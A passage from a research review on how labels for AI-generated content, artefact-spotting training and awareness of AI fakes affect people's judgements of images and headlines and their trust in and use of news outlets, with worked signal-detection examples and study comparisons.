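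Labels on text have a similar effect. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. The headlines came in human versions, written by journalists or fact-checking sites' original sources, and in versions written by ChatGPT. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of its accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and for human and AI versions. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the writing itself doesn't explain their reaction to the label.

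A "false" label lowered ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times as much as an "AI-generated" label, so people did not simply read "AI-generated" as "false". Altay and Gilardi therefore recommend labelling false AI content as false. This is sensible but harder to do, because someone has to check whether a claim is true, while a platform can sometimes tell from a file that AI made it.

A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and Britain, tested what readers thought the label meant. The label had no significant effect on people who were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only among people who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and among those who were given no explanation and had apparently assumed full automation.

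Article 50 could make that assumption more accurate for text. Because the law exempts text that a person has properly reviewed, a labelled article will more often be one that nobody has checked, so a little extra doubt is reasonable. The law has no equivalent exemption for pictures, so an editor who has verified every fact in a story may still have to label a realistic AI image beside it.

In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts, even when the posts were true. Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science posts less credible to their 433 participants. The Debrief reported that disclosure made misinformation more credible in the same experiment. That result conflicts with the studies by Höltervennhoff's team and by Altay and Gilardi,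 in which labels lowered belief in false claims too. Perhaps some readers treat AI as an authority on science, but until someone replicates the result, it is weak evidence that labels directly increase belief in false claims.

### What a missing label comes to mean

When some items carry labels, people may draw conclusions about the items that don't. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied this with fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. A headline without a warning might be unchecked, or it might have been checked and found to be true. If readers give any weight to the second possibility, warnings on some false headlines will make false headlines without warnings more believable.

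They used a Bayesian model to show that this can happen even to a perfectly rational reader. In the simplest case, fact-checkers never make mistakes and check a share q of all headlines. A true headline then never receives a warning, while a false one escapes with probability 1 − q. For a headline without a warning,

odds that it is true = prior odds × 1/(1 − q)

A reader may think a headline is as likely to be true as false. If she believes that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, the absence of a warning should raise her estimate that the headline is true from 50% to 67%. If she believes they examine one in twenty, her estimate should rise only to 51%. The inference is sound in both cases, and does harm only when she overestimates how many headlines fact-checkers examine.

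In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. They found the tagged headlines somewhat less believable, and the untagged ones, true and false, somewhat more believable, than did the group that saw no tags. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing. It also tested a remedy that follows from the model. If fact-checkers tag true headlines as well as false ones, a missing tag means only that a headline is unchecked. Adding "TRUE" tags eliminated the effect on untagged headlines and slightly reversed it.

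Unlike a missing fact-checker's warning, a missing AI label suggests at most that an image is a real photograph, not that its caption is true. In two experiments, people made the more defensible inference, that unlabelled content is more likely to be authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reported that when Germans saw labels on some images in Instagram-style posts, the unlabelled images seemed slightly more authentic to them, by about a fifth of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some items made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

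Höltervennhoff's participants even became more willing to believe false claims shown with real photographs. This happened even in the group that saw accurate labels, so better labelling might not prevent the error. People may have assumed that the platform was flagging falsehoods in general, or focused so much on AI that they forgot a real photograph can have a false caption.

Altay and Gilardi, on the other hand, found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. Pictures and text may differ because a photograph can seem to prove a claim in a way that a human-written headline cannot. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. In their second experiment, labels raised the ratings of unlabelled headlines by an estimated 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The labels lowered the ratings of labelled headlines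 by 0.11 points. A spillover a fifth of that size, as in the German study, would be a drop of about 0.02 points, which their data cannot rule out.

Explaining a labelling policy may not prevent the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that the effect persists when participants receive such an explanation. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Labelling a profile as AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. The meaning of a label therefore depends partly on the unlabelled items around it.

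### Labels that are wrong

Platforms fail to label a great deal of AI-made content. They rely mainly on uploaders to disclose it or on data attached to the file, but uploaders can lie and a screenshot removes the data. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded AI content that carried standard signals of its origin, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it. Among deepfakes that experts had identified in areas of high public risk, 33% had a platform label.

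Platforms also put AI labels on genuine material. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. Wrong labels can persuade people. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, such a label raised suspicion of the real bar video from about the middle of the scale to "maybe" a deepfake, but in their third experiment, labelling the real video of the influencer had little effect.

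The two kinds of error have different consequences. Suppose a platform labels 33% of the 50 fakes in the invented feed and mistakenly labels 1% of the 950 genuine items (the 1% is a guess). It would then label about 16 or 17 fakes and 9 or 10 genuine items, so more than a third of the labels would be wrong. Among the 974 items without a label, 3.4% would be fake, compared with 5% of the whole feed. A viewer should take such a label seriously but not treat it as proof, and should take very little reassurance from its absence.

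People do not seem to make this adjustment by themselves. In one of Altay and Gilardi's groups, half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones carried the AI label, so it gave no information about who had written them. The label still lowered ratings of both. Those participants could not have known that the labels were random. Höltervennhoff's participants had more of a hint, because their instructions described a system for labelling images that "might" be AI-made, but those who saw labels with errors still relied on them when judging claims beside AI images.

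Many people already suspect that labels are unreliable. Among Höltervennhoff's participants who saw only correct labels, 67% later said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% said they had noticed real images with a wrong label, although there were no such images. The questions may have suggested these errors to them, but most participants evidently found them plausible. Even so, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. In the team's focus groups, some people said they could tolerate an occasional error, while others said that even rare ones would destroy their trust.

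Researchers do not yet know how viewers respond when they learn a label's actual error rate, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for experiments to test this. LeeYouk built a prototype feed that shows an AI detector's verdict next to the creator's own account of how they used AI, to make the detector's limits visible. The 15 viewers who tried it questioned the detector's reliability, but the study was too small to show whether their judgements improved. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, present answers to a survey on AI misinformation, but the respondents are characters played by a language model, so their answers cannot settle how real viewers would respond. The researchers use these simulated respondents to find badly worded questions before they survey real people.

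A notice that labels can be wrong could act as a general warning. Viewers told only that mistakes happen may discount correct and incorrect labels alike, and so lose some of the help labels give in deciding which items to doubt. Separate figures for missed fakes and wrongly labelled genuine items would at least let viewers judge how far to trust a label and how far to trust the absence of one. An experiment testing such notices would need to include both kinds of error, and enough genuine items to show whether people had become better at using labels or had only stopped trusting them.

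## Training people to spot AI-made images

When a platform leaves a fake unlabelled, or labels a real photograph by mistake, viewers have to rely on their own judgement. Artefact training is meant to improve that judgement by teaching people to recognise the visible mistakes, or artefacts, that image generators make. Unlike a general warning, it gives viewers something to look for in each picture, so it could improve their sensitivity as well as shift their threshold. In most experiments it has done both to some extent.

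### What the training teaches

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2026) wrote tips on the same five kinds of flaw that Kamali and colleagues taught to intelligence analysts. Anatomical errors include missing, extra or merged fingers. Stylistic errors include glossy skin and a look borrowed from magazines or films. Functional errors arise because a generator has no working knowledge of objects. In one example, a saucer floats under a cup. The example for physics is a man brushing his teeth whose reflection holds the brush in the wrong arm. The example for cultural fit is the well-known fake of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket.

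People seldom look for such flaws unprompted. Geissler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 2% of participants inspected images systematically, for instance by zooming in, although doing so helped. Many viewers may therefore miss flaws they could see if they looked.

A flaw helps people spot fakes only if it is much more common in fakes than in real photographs, and some tips meet this condition better than others. The tip about cultural fit has people judge whether a scene is likely, so it also counts against genuine pictures of surprising events. Guo and colleagues told people to be suspicious of a crisp subject against a blurred background, but portrait photographers create that effect on purpose. Their other two tips were to look for odd details, such as extra fingers, and for garbled text. The blur tip may help explain why the three together lowered belief in real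 headlines as much as general advice did.

### Three studies of faces

Three studies published in 2025 tested artefact training on close-up portraits. Most of the fakes came from StyleGAN, a family of generators that produces faces of people who do not exist.

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025), Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 people one of three lessons. One pointed out artefacts in accessories, skin and backgrounds. Another showed real faces, then a synthetic face of the same gender and ethnicity, to give people a sense of how generators work. The third combined the two. Participants judged 32 faces before training and 32 after each of two sessions. All three lessons improved detection of synthetic faces. Kamali and colleagues report the gain as nearly 20 percentage points, with accuracy on real faces falling by 5 points.

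Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found that trained people caught more synthetic faces but also mistook more real faces for fakes. Halfway through a test of 32 faces, 95 people learned to examine a face region by region for artefacts, while 89 others had a coffee break. Afterwards, the trained group caught 79.1% of the synthetic faces, against 58.3% in the control group, but correctly identified only 63.2% of the real ones, against 78.4%. Overall accuracy was 2.8 points higher with training, not a significant difference (p = 0.08).

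These averages give a d′ of about 1.15 with training and 0.99 without, and a c of −0.24 with training and 0.29 without. In the hypothetical feed of 1,000 items, trained viewers would catch about 10 more of the 50 fakes than untrained viewers, but would also doubt about 144 more of the 950 genuine items.

Training helped people spot the hardest fakes, which the overall figures don't show. Half of the synthetic faces came from a StyleGAN-type generator. Without training, people caught only 23.9% of these, about the rate at which they called real faces fake. With training they caught 63.2%, which raises d′ for these faces from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The other half came from a diffusion model, the type behind most current image generators. People already caught 92.7% of those without training, so training could add little, and it still made them less accurate on real faces. Each figure is based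 on only four test images, so another set could give a different result.

Gray and colleagues used a five-minute lesson that pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of a mouth, then gave ten practice faces with feedback. Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance because they judged StyleGAN3 faces to be real more often than photographs. Training raised the share of fakes they caught from 31% to 51%, and their d′, a measure of discrimination in which zero is chance, from −0.49 to −0.07. This brought them roughly to chance, so they still could not tell fakes from photographs. Among super-recognisers, who have exceptional memory for faces, the share of fakes caught rose from 41% to 64% and d′ from 0.02 to 0.74.

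Both groups tended to answer "real" before training and showed no clear tendency either way afterwards. Their average sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) scores suggest that the share of real faces judged real fell by about 5 percentage points among ordinary viewers after training and stayed about the same among super-recognisers.

A second task shows that the training did more than make people suspicious. Participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, so being readier to say "fake" would not help. Trained super-recognisers chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Among ordinary viewers, the trained group scored 48% and the untrained group 42%. Gray's team recruited the trained and untrained groups separately rather than assigning people at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gain.

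### Five lessons compared

Geissler's team tested lessons on more varied pictures, including street scenes and groups of people. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112. One group read the five tips, and another read them beside annotated examples. A third played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on the error in each picture. A fourth practised on five real and five fake images with feedback but no tips, and a fifth read a paragraph about how image generators work. Everyone, including an untrained control group, then judged ten fakes and five real photographs.

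The illustrated tips worked best. People who read them caught 74.3% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% in the control group, and the tips without pictures raised the figure to 68.8%. The game, the practice and the paragraph made no significant difference. Accuracy on real images was 80.0% with the illustrated tips and 84.0% in the control group.

From these averages, d′ was about 1.28 in the control group and 1.49 with the illustrated tips, while c was about 0.35 in the control group and 0.09 with the tips. The tips made people better at telling fakes from photographs and also readier to say "fake". In the invented feed, viewers given the tips would catch 6 or 7 more fakes but also doubt about 38 more genuine items. That is roughly 6 more genuine items doubted for each extra fake caught, compared with about 18 for the notice that Ternovski's team placed above videos.

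Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their data cannot establish this. They used equivalence tests and set 5 percentage points as the smallest change that would matter. For the illustrated tips, the 98% confidence interval for the change in scores on real images ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2. They correctly report this result as undecided, but then count it as support for the hypothesis that the lessons do not add scepticism. Each participant judged only five real images, so changing one answer moved a person's score by 20 points.

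The team's second study, which used the same materials and preregistered hypotheses, is more reassuring about the illustrated tips. Among the 561 people analysed, those who read the illustrated tips caught 81.1% of the fakes, compared with 68.5% in the control group. They accepted 83.1% of the real images, compared with 83.3% in the control group. The best estimate is that the tips barely reduced acceptance of real images, but the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 7 points.

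In the same study, people who played the game caught 77.7% of the fakes, significantly more than the control group, but accepted only 74.8% of the real images as real. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell real images from fakes, was about 1.43, against 1.45 in the control group, so the game had made them more suspicious but no more skilled.

Some of the benefit of the illustrated tips seems to last. In the first study, people who had read them caught 68.4% of a new set of fakes two weeks later, against 63.5% in the control group. The difference was not significant, but only about 130 people in each of these groups came back, so the test could easily have missed a gain of that size. In the second study, the figures were 77.5% and 68.9%, a significant difference. The two results suggest that people kept about two fifths to two thirds of the original gain. Gray and colleagues also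 cite an experiment by Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham in which training on synthetic faces still helped after 20 days.

### What the intelligence analysts learned

Kamali's study of 32 US intelligence analysts seems to show that training has no downside. Kamali reports that, across 2,544 judgements, a half-hour session raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, and attributes most of this to a gain of 14.2 points on real images (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7). If that were right, training would have reduced distrust of genuine pictures.

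However, the figures of 9 and 14.2 do not measure the effect of training. The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts judged A before the training and B after it, and the other group did the reverse. Let a and b be untrained accuracy on the two sets, and let t be the effect of training. The group that finished with A improved by a + t − b, and the group that finished with B improved by b + t − a. The paper's headline figures are the difference between these two improvements:

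(a + t − b) − (b + t − a) = 2(a − b)

Subtracting one group's improvement from the other's cancels out the training effect and leaves twice the amount by which set A was easier than set B. The average of the two improvements equals the training effect, t. In the paper's regression results, accuracy rose by 1 point in one group and 10 in the other, so training raised it by about 5.5 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones.

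The paper's signal detection analysis averages over both groups and agrees with the smaller figures. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and c fell by 0.12, a slight move towards "fake" that was not significant (p = 0.23). The training therefore sharpened the analysts' judgement, but mostly by helping them catch fakes. With so few analysts, it is still plausible that accuracy on real images fell by a few points. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could come from practice, although Geissler's control group did not improve significantly between its two tests.

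The analysts' written comments suggest that they learned to look at more than bodies. Before training, 58% of the comments mentioned anatomy, and many were as vague as "something looks off". After training, 44% mentioned anatomy, and more comments named misplaced or impossible objects, such as the levitating chair seat one analyst noticed.

### Why the cost to real images varies

The table compares the results. The d′ and c values for Rehman, Geissler and Kamali, and Gray's figures for real faces, are approximate because they come from group averages.

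| Study and lesson | Fakes caught, untrained → trained | Real images accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman, faces | 58% → 79% | 78% → 63% | 0.99 → 1.15 | 0.29 → −0.24 |
| Gray, ordinary viewers | 31% → 51% | 54% → 49% | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Gray, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 63% → 64% | 0.02 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.02 |
| Geissler, illustrated tips, first study | 61% → 74% | 84% → 80% | 1.28 → 1.49 | 0.35 → 0.09 |
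| Geissler, illustrated tips, second study | 68% → 81% | 83% → 83% | 1.45 → 1.84 | 0.24 → 0.04 |
| Geissler, game, second study | 68% → 78% | 83% → 75% | 1.45 → 1.43 | 0.24 → −0.05 |
| Kamali, analysts | 78% → 86% | 64% → 67% | 1.1 → 1.5 | −0.2 → −0.3 |

c fell in every row, so training made people somewhat more willing to say "fake". They accepted fewer real images unless their sensitivity rose enough to make up for it.

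One proposed explanation is that people who see only fakes during training start to judge real images as fake too. In Chen's experiment, a second session of artefact training tended to lower accuracy on real faces. The other two lessons included real faces, which Chen and colleagues think limited the tendency to call everything synthetic. But those lessons also taught different things, so the real faces may not be the reason. Geissler's illustrated tips did little harm to judgements of real photographs, even though they contained none. Gray's practice round did include real faces, and ordinary viewers still accepted fewer real faces afterwards.

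The choice of real images may matter more than their number. Kamali's training used only seven real images alongside 50 fakes, but the real ones had flaws unrelated to AI, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to teach analysts that an oddity does not prove a picture is AI-made. The instructor also told analysts to ask whether an image showed anything that generators tend to do badly, which could be a reason to accept it as real. This is a plausible way to keep analysts from mistaking real images for fakes, but nobody has tested it separately from the rest of the session.

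Feedback alone helps little. Geissler's participants who practised on ten images without tips did no better than the control group on either fakes or real photographs. Chen's team describes an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people judged 128 faces, with feedback after each one, and did not improve during the task. Being told the answer may teach people only about that picture. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 80 people discuss news pictures and headlines with a chatbot. Accuracy on the items they discussed rose from about 60% to 90%, but accuracy on new items, judged without the chatbot, was again about 60%.

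Repeating the training looks riskier, judging by Chen's second session, though that is a single result. Someone who hears the same list of flaws twice may learn few new signs but become more convinced that there are flaws to find.

Expertise doesn't explain the pattern either. Before training, Kamali's analysts judged images about as well as the general public. Those with no digital forensics experience gained 9.2 points, compared with 2.0 for those with more than a year's experience, but each group had only about ten people. The beginners also started lower, so they had more room to improve. Gray's super-recognisers and ordinary viewers had similar gains in sensitivity. Only the ordinary viewers seem to have become less accurate on real faces, perhaps because many of the flaws they saw weren't there.

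The type of picture probably matters as well. The three face studies used close-ups, which leave out hands, signs and most objects, so a trained viewer has to look for subtle oddities in skin and hair that real faces also have. Rehman's participants saw each face for at most 15 seconds. The analysts judged whole scenes as well as portraits, had no time limit for each image and took 27 seconds on average. Scenes can contain errors, such as a levitating chair, that are rare in real photographs and that a viewer can confirm with enough time.

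### How long the cues last

A lesson in spotting fakes can go out of date even if people remember it. For example, if hands look mangled in 40% of fakes and in 1% of real photographs, where fingers cross or hide one another, then in a feed where 5% of pictures are fake, a picture with a mangled hand has about a 68% chance of being fake. If better generators cut the share of fakes with mangled hands to 5%, that chance drops to about 21%. A viewer who still rejects every such picture will be wrong about four times out of five.

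Research on passport fraud shows that training can fail when images lack obvious flaws. Fraudsters can morph two people's photographs into one, so that both can use the same passport. Gray and colleagues describe one study in which training people to notice blurred hair and jawlines helped them detect morphs. In another, the researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

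The training studies used fakes that are already old. Kamali's analysts trained in 2024 on images from then-current versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and Geissler's example pictures came mostly from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. None of these experiments tested training on images like the ChatGPT portraits in Kramer's study, which viewers mostly took for photographs. Rehman and colleagues say trainers will have to adapt their guidelines to future generators.

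Geissler and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that careful looking is a skill that doesn't depend on any one generator, and that many propagandists will keep using cheap, lower-quality tools. The second point is fair for now, but cheap tools improve too, and anyone making a fake can discard the pictures with obvious flaws. Careful looking also helps only while fakes contain flaws that people can see. The tips are at least short and easy to revise, so teachers could replace a cue once it stops working, if someone keeps checking how often each cue appears in current fakes and in real photographs.

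Another approach is to teach differences other than flaws. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people to attend to their overall impression of a face, teaching six qualities that included symmetry, attractiveness and memorability. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* explains that synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, but that untrained viewers often take these qualities as signs of a real person. Everyone improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers were almost perfect. Comparison with a separate group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, and an online replication succeeded.

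This fits Gray's finding that untrained viewers did worse than chance. They were detecting a real difference between the two kinds of face but mistaking which kind it indicated. If a viewer with a d′ of −0.49 reversed all her answers, her d′ would become 0.49, even though she could see no more than before. Correcting this mistake could help viewers much more than giving them a list of flaws that are often absent.

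The training might also stay useful for longer if generators keep producing faces close to the average. But developers could change that too, and so could a user who asks for an asymmetrical, forgettable face. Dawel's team has so far shown the benefit only for StyleGAN faces and has not established how long it lasts. A test with photographs of unusually attractive real people would show whether the training makes viewers mistake them for fakes.

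## Trust in news and the turn to reliable sources

When a picture has no visible flaws, viewers can still check who published it, but this helps only if they trust some publishers more than others. Warnings about AI fakes could make people doubt newspapers and broadcasters along with everyone else, or could send people to the outlets most likely to have checked what they publish. *It's All Fake News* (2025) describes a third possibility, in which people who grow sceptical of the news media turn to alternative channels.

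Surveys alone are a poor way to find out which of these happens, because people may say they trust a newspaper less but read it as much as before. An experiment with German newspaper readers measured what they said and what they did, and the two moved in opposite directions.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

*Süddeutsche Zeitung* is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, it invited subscribers by email, and some website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the 17,199 people who took part. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

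About half the participants, chosen at random, took a quiz on AI images. They saw three pairs of pictures, each with a real photograph and an AI-generated image based on another real photograph. For each pair, they said whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw the same real photographs beside the photographs the AI images were based on, and had to say which countries the pictures were taken in.

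Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. More than a third got none right, and about one in 40 got all three. The control group got 88% right on its geography quiz. On a scale from 0 (very easy) to 6 (very hard), readers rated the AI quiz 4.7 on average and the geography quiz 1.5.

All participants then rated how much of a problem it is that people can easily create and spread realistic disinformation. The control group's average was already about 5.5 out of 6, which left little room for an increase, but the AI quiz still raised the rating by 0.22 points, or 0.31 standard deviations. The quiz also lowered trust in every outlet on the list.

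| Outlet | Average trust in the control group (out of 3) | Change after the AI quiz, in points | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD/ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

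All these drops are statistically significant but small. The fall in trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was the same as if one in 50 readers had rated it one point lower. In an earlier version of the paper, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, while the July 2026 figure is 0.05. The difference seems to come mainly from scaling. The average rating across outlets fell by 0.037 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations of that average, while the typical fall for a single outlet was between 0.05 and 0.06 standard deviations.

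For about 6,000 of the participants, the team could link the survey to visits and subscriptions. In the three days after the quiz, daily visits to the newspaper's pages rose by about 2.5% relative to the control group, with a wide confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.6%. The increase amounts to roughly one extra visit for every three readers over the three days. The effect then shrank to 1.4% in days six to ten and 0.7% in days 16 to 20, and neither figure was statistically significant.

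After five months, about 2.9% of the readers who took the AI quiz had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4.1% of the control group, so the quiz cut cancellations by almost a third. The difference of 1.2 percentage points (confidence interval about 0.3 to 2.1) amounts to about 37 people in this sample.

These two results are hard to reconcile. The extra visits had mostly faded within three weeks, but the gap in subscriptions grew from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five. The gap could grow only if readers who had taken the AI quiz kept cancelling less often for months after an exercise that took about four minutes. Renewal dates may partly explain this, since a reader who came to value the paper more in March might not have had to decide whether to renew until July. With so few cancellations, chance could also explain some of the growth.

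The team ruled out several simpler explanations for the extra visits. Readers did not click on more articles about AI, they did not arrive through social media, and the result held when the team excluded visits to the paper's other surveys. The control group had also taken a quiz, so the pleasure of taking one cannot explain the difference. The AI quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for a subscription, so here too their answers did not predict their behaviour.

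Readers who found their quiz hard seemed to react more. Their visits rose by 2.6% over five days, compared with 0.5% among those who found it easier, and their retention rose by 1.6 points, compared with 0.7. The trial's public registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), planned to compare people by how well they did but didn't predict which group would respond more. The difference between the groups could still be due to chance, and readers who struggle with AI pictures may differ in other ways from readers who struggle with geography. Early publicity put more emphasis on this comparison. *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025) reported that visits rose by 4% among the readers who struggled most.

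### Why people might read a paper they trust less

Campante and colleagues explain the results with a model in which readers want accurate information and each outlet sends a noisy signal of the truth. Noise is measured as variance, the average squared error of the signal. Generative AI adds an amount Δ to the noise of every ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can check pictures and keep some fakes out, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its reports are less reliable than before, so readers have reason to trust them less. But ordinary outlets have lost more reliability, so readers may rely on the trustworthy outlet more.

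For example, suppose a reader combines a newspaper with a social media feed, and their errors are independent. The best way to combine them is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance. The numbers below are invented, with Δ set at 2.

| Situation | Noise of the newspaper | Noise of the feed | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Newspaper keeps out no fakes (α = 1) | 3 | 4 | 57% |
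| Newspaper keeps out half the added noise (α = 0.5) | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Newspaper keeps out three quarters (α = 0.25) | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |

If AI adds the same amount of noise to both, the reader relies less on the newspaper, because its noise triples while the feed's only doubles. In the last row, the newspaper is 50% noisier than before, yet the reader relies on it more. She is still worse off than before AI fakes, because the variance of her best overall estimate has risen from 0.67 to 1.09.

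In this version of the model, the newspaper gains only if α is smaller than its original noise divided by the feed's, which here is 0.5. An outlet with a tenth of its rival's noise would have to keep out nine tenths of the added noise just to hold its position. Campante and colleagues likewise expect demand to grow only for outlets that are trustworthy enough. In an extension of the model, outlets can invest in lowering α, and they generally invest more when there is more misinformation.

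The trust ratings don't settle whether the model is right. Under the model, trust should fall further in weaker outlets. It did as a percentage of the starting rating, with X losing about 12% and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* less than 1%, but in standard deviations the two lost about the same. The visit data are also inconclusive, because the team tracked only the newspaper's own pages. Readers may have switched to it from social media, as in the model, or they may have read more of everything because they were worried.

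A reader's behaviour also depends on what she believes α to be for each outlet. Subscribers to a respected newspaper presumably think it checks its pictures. Someone who thinks that newspapers spread fakes and that a particular YouTube channel exposes them would assign the low α to the channel, and the same quiz could then lead her to it. The model therefore also allows for a turn to alternative channels. Whether people turn to reliable sources depends on how well they could already rank sources by reliability.

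### Beyond one newspaper's subscribers

The experiment included few people of that kind. Of the 17,199 participants, 94% were subscribers, and the control group rated the paper 2.91 out of 3. Those whose visits the team could track opened its pages almost five times a day, and even among them, visits increased only for heavy readers. The results are good evidence about loyal customers of one newspaper, but little evidence about people who distrust the press or seldom read it.

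It is also unclear how long the worry lasts. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference in concern between treated and untreated people (−0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.77). The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect of the original size. The team also detected no difference in trust, although *Süddeutsche Zeitung* scored so close to the maximum in this sample that its rating could hardly have risen. Because these were different people, the survey is not direct evidence that the first group's concern faded.

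The same researchers have since run a much larger trial. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a plan to divide about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three equal groups in September 2025. One group would get an email with an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another an email with a different story, and the third no email. The registry lists the trial as completed, but the team's July 2026 presentation included none of its results. The registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so the trial may confirm that awareness brings readers to the newspaper without showing whether they trust it less.

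Other research gives some support for a turn to established outlets. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found in two experiments that reading news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. The proposed explanation is that such coverage makes people value traditional journalistic standards more. The coverage also tends to blame social media explicitly, which directs readers' doubt there. The German quiz used the kind of photographs that newspapers print, and gave readers no reason to think the problem was limited to social media. This may be why trust in print rose in the experiments but fell after the quiz.

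People also say they would turn to established media. Heise's *Europeans* reported a Vodafone Institute survey of 12,086 eligible voters, who saw traditional media, AI detectors and state regulation as the main protection against AI fakes and rated their own media literacy as less effective. These are only stated preferences, though, and the German readers' answers about trust and price poorly predicted their behaviour.

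When a newspaper discloses its own use of AI, both trust and subscriptions can fall. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people political and lifestyle news with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust scores and the rate at which people chose to subscribe, but both disclosures led people to check sources more often. In Campante's model, such a disclosure may persuade readers that the newspaper adds noise of its own, which would raise its α. The finding is tentative with only 40 participants, but the increase in checking matters to the question of distrust because someone who looks up a source has not yet decided to reject the story.

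### When more of the news is false

Besides warning people that much of what they see is fake, researchers have tested the effect of showing them a higher share of false news. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2023) describes two experiments in which 2,735 Americans each rated about 18 headlines. The share of false headlines was 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83%, depending on the group.

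People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. They were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

The effect on scepticism is less certain. The 2023 preprint reported that a higher share of false news made people more likely to reject true headlines, but according to the published abstract, reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (2025), it did not affect how accurate people thought the headlines were. Both versions describe 2,735 participants, so any effect on judgements was probably small enough to depend on the analysis. Both versions also report a fall in trust. As in the German experiment, people's general attitude to the news changed, but how they treated particular news items did not change to match.

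*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* found that people's judgements shift with the mix of headlines they see. In an experiment and a repeat that rewarded accuracy, people shown mostly true or mostly false headlines made more errors, and faster ones, on the rarer kind. After seeing many false headlines, they were more likely to judge a true one false. This would be expected if people were learning the base rate, and it is the opposite of what Groh's participants did when most of the political speeches they judged were fabricated.

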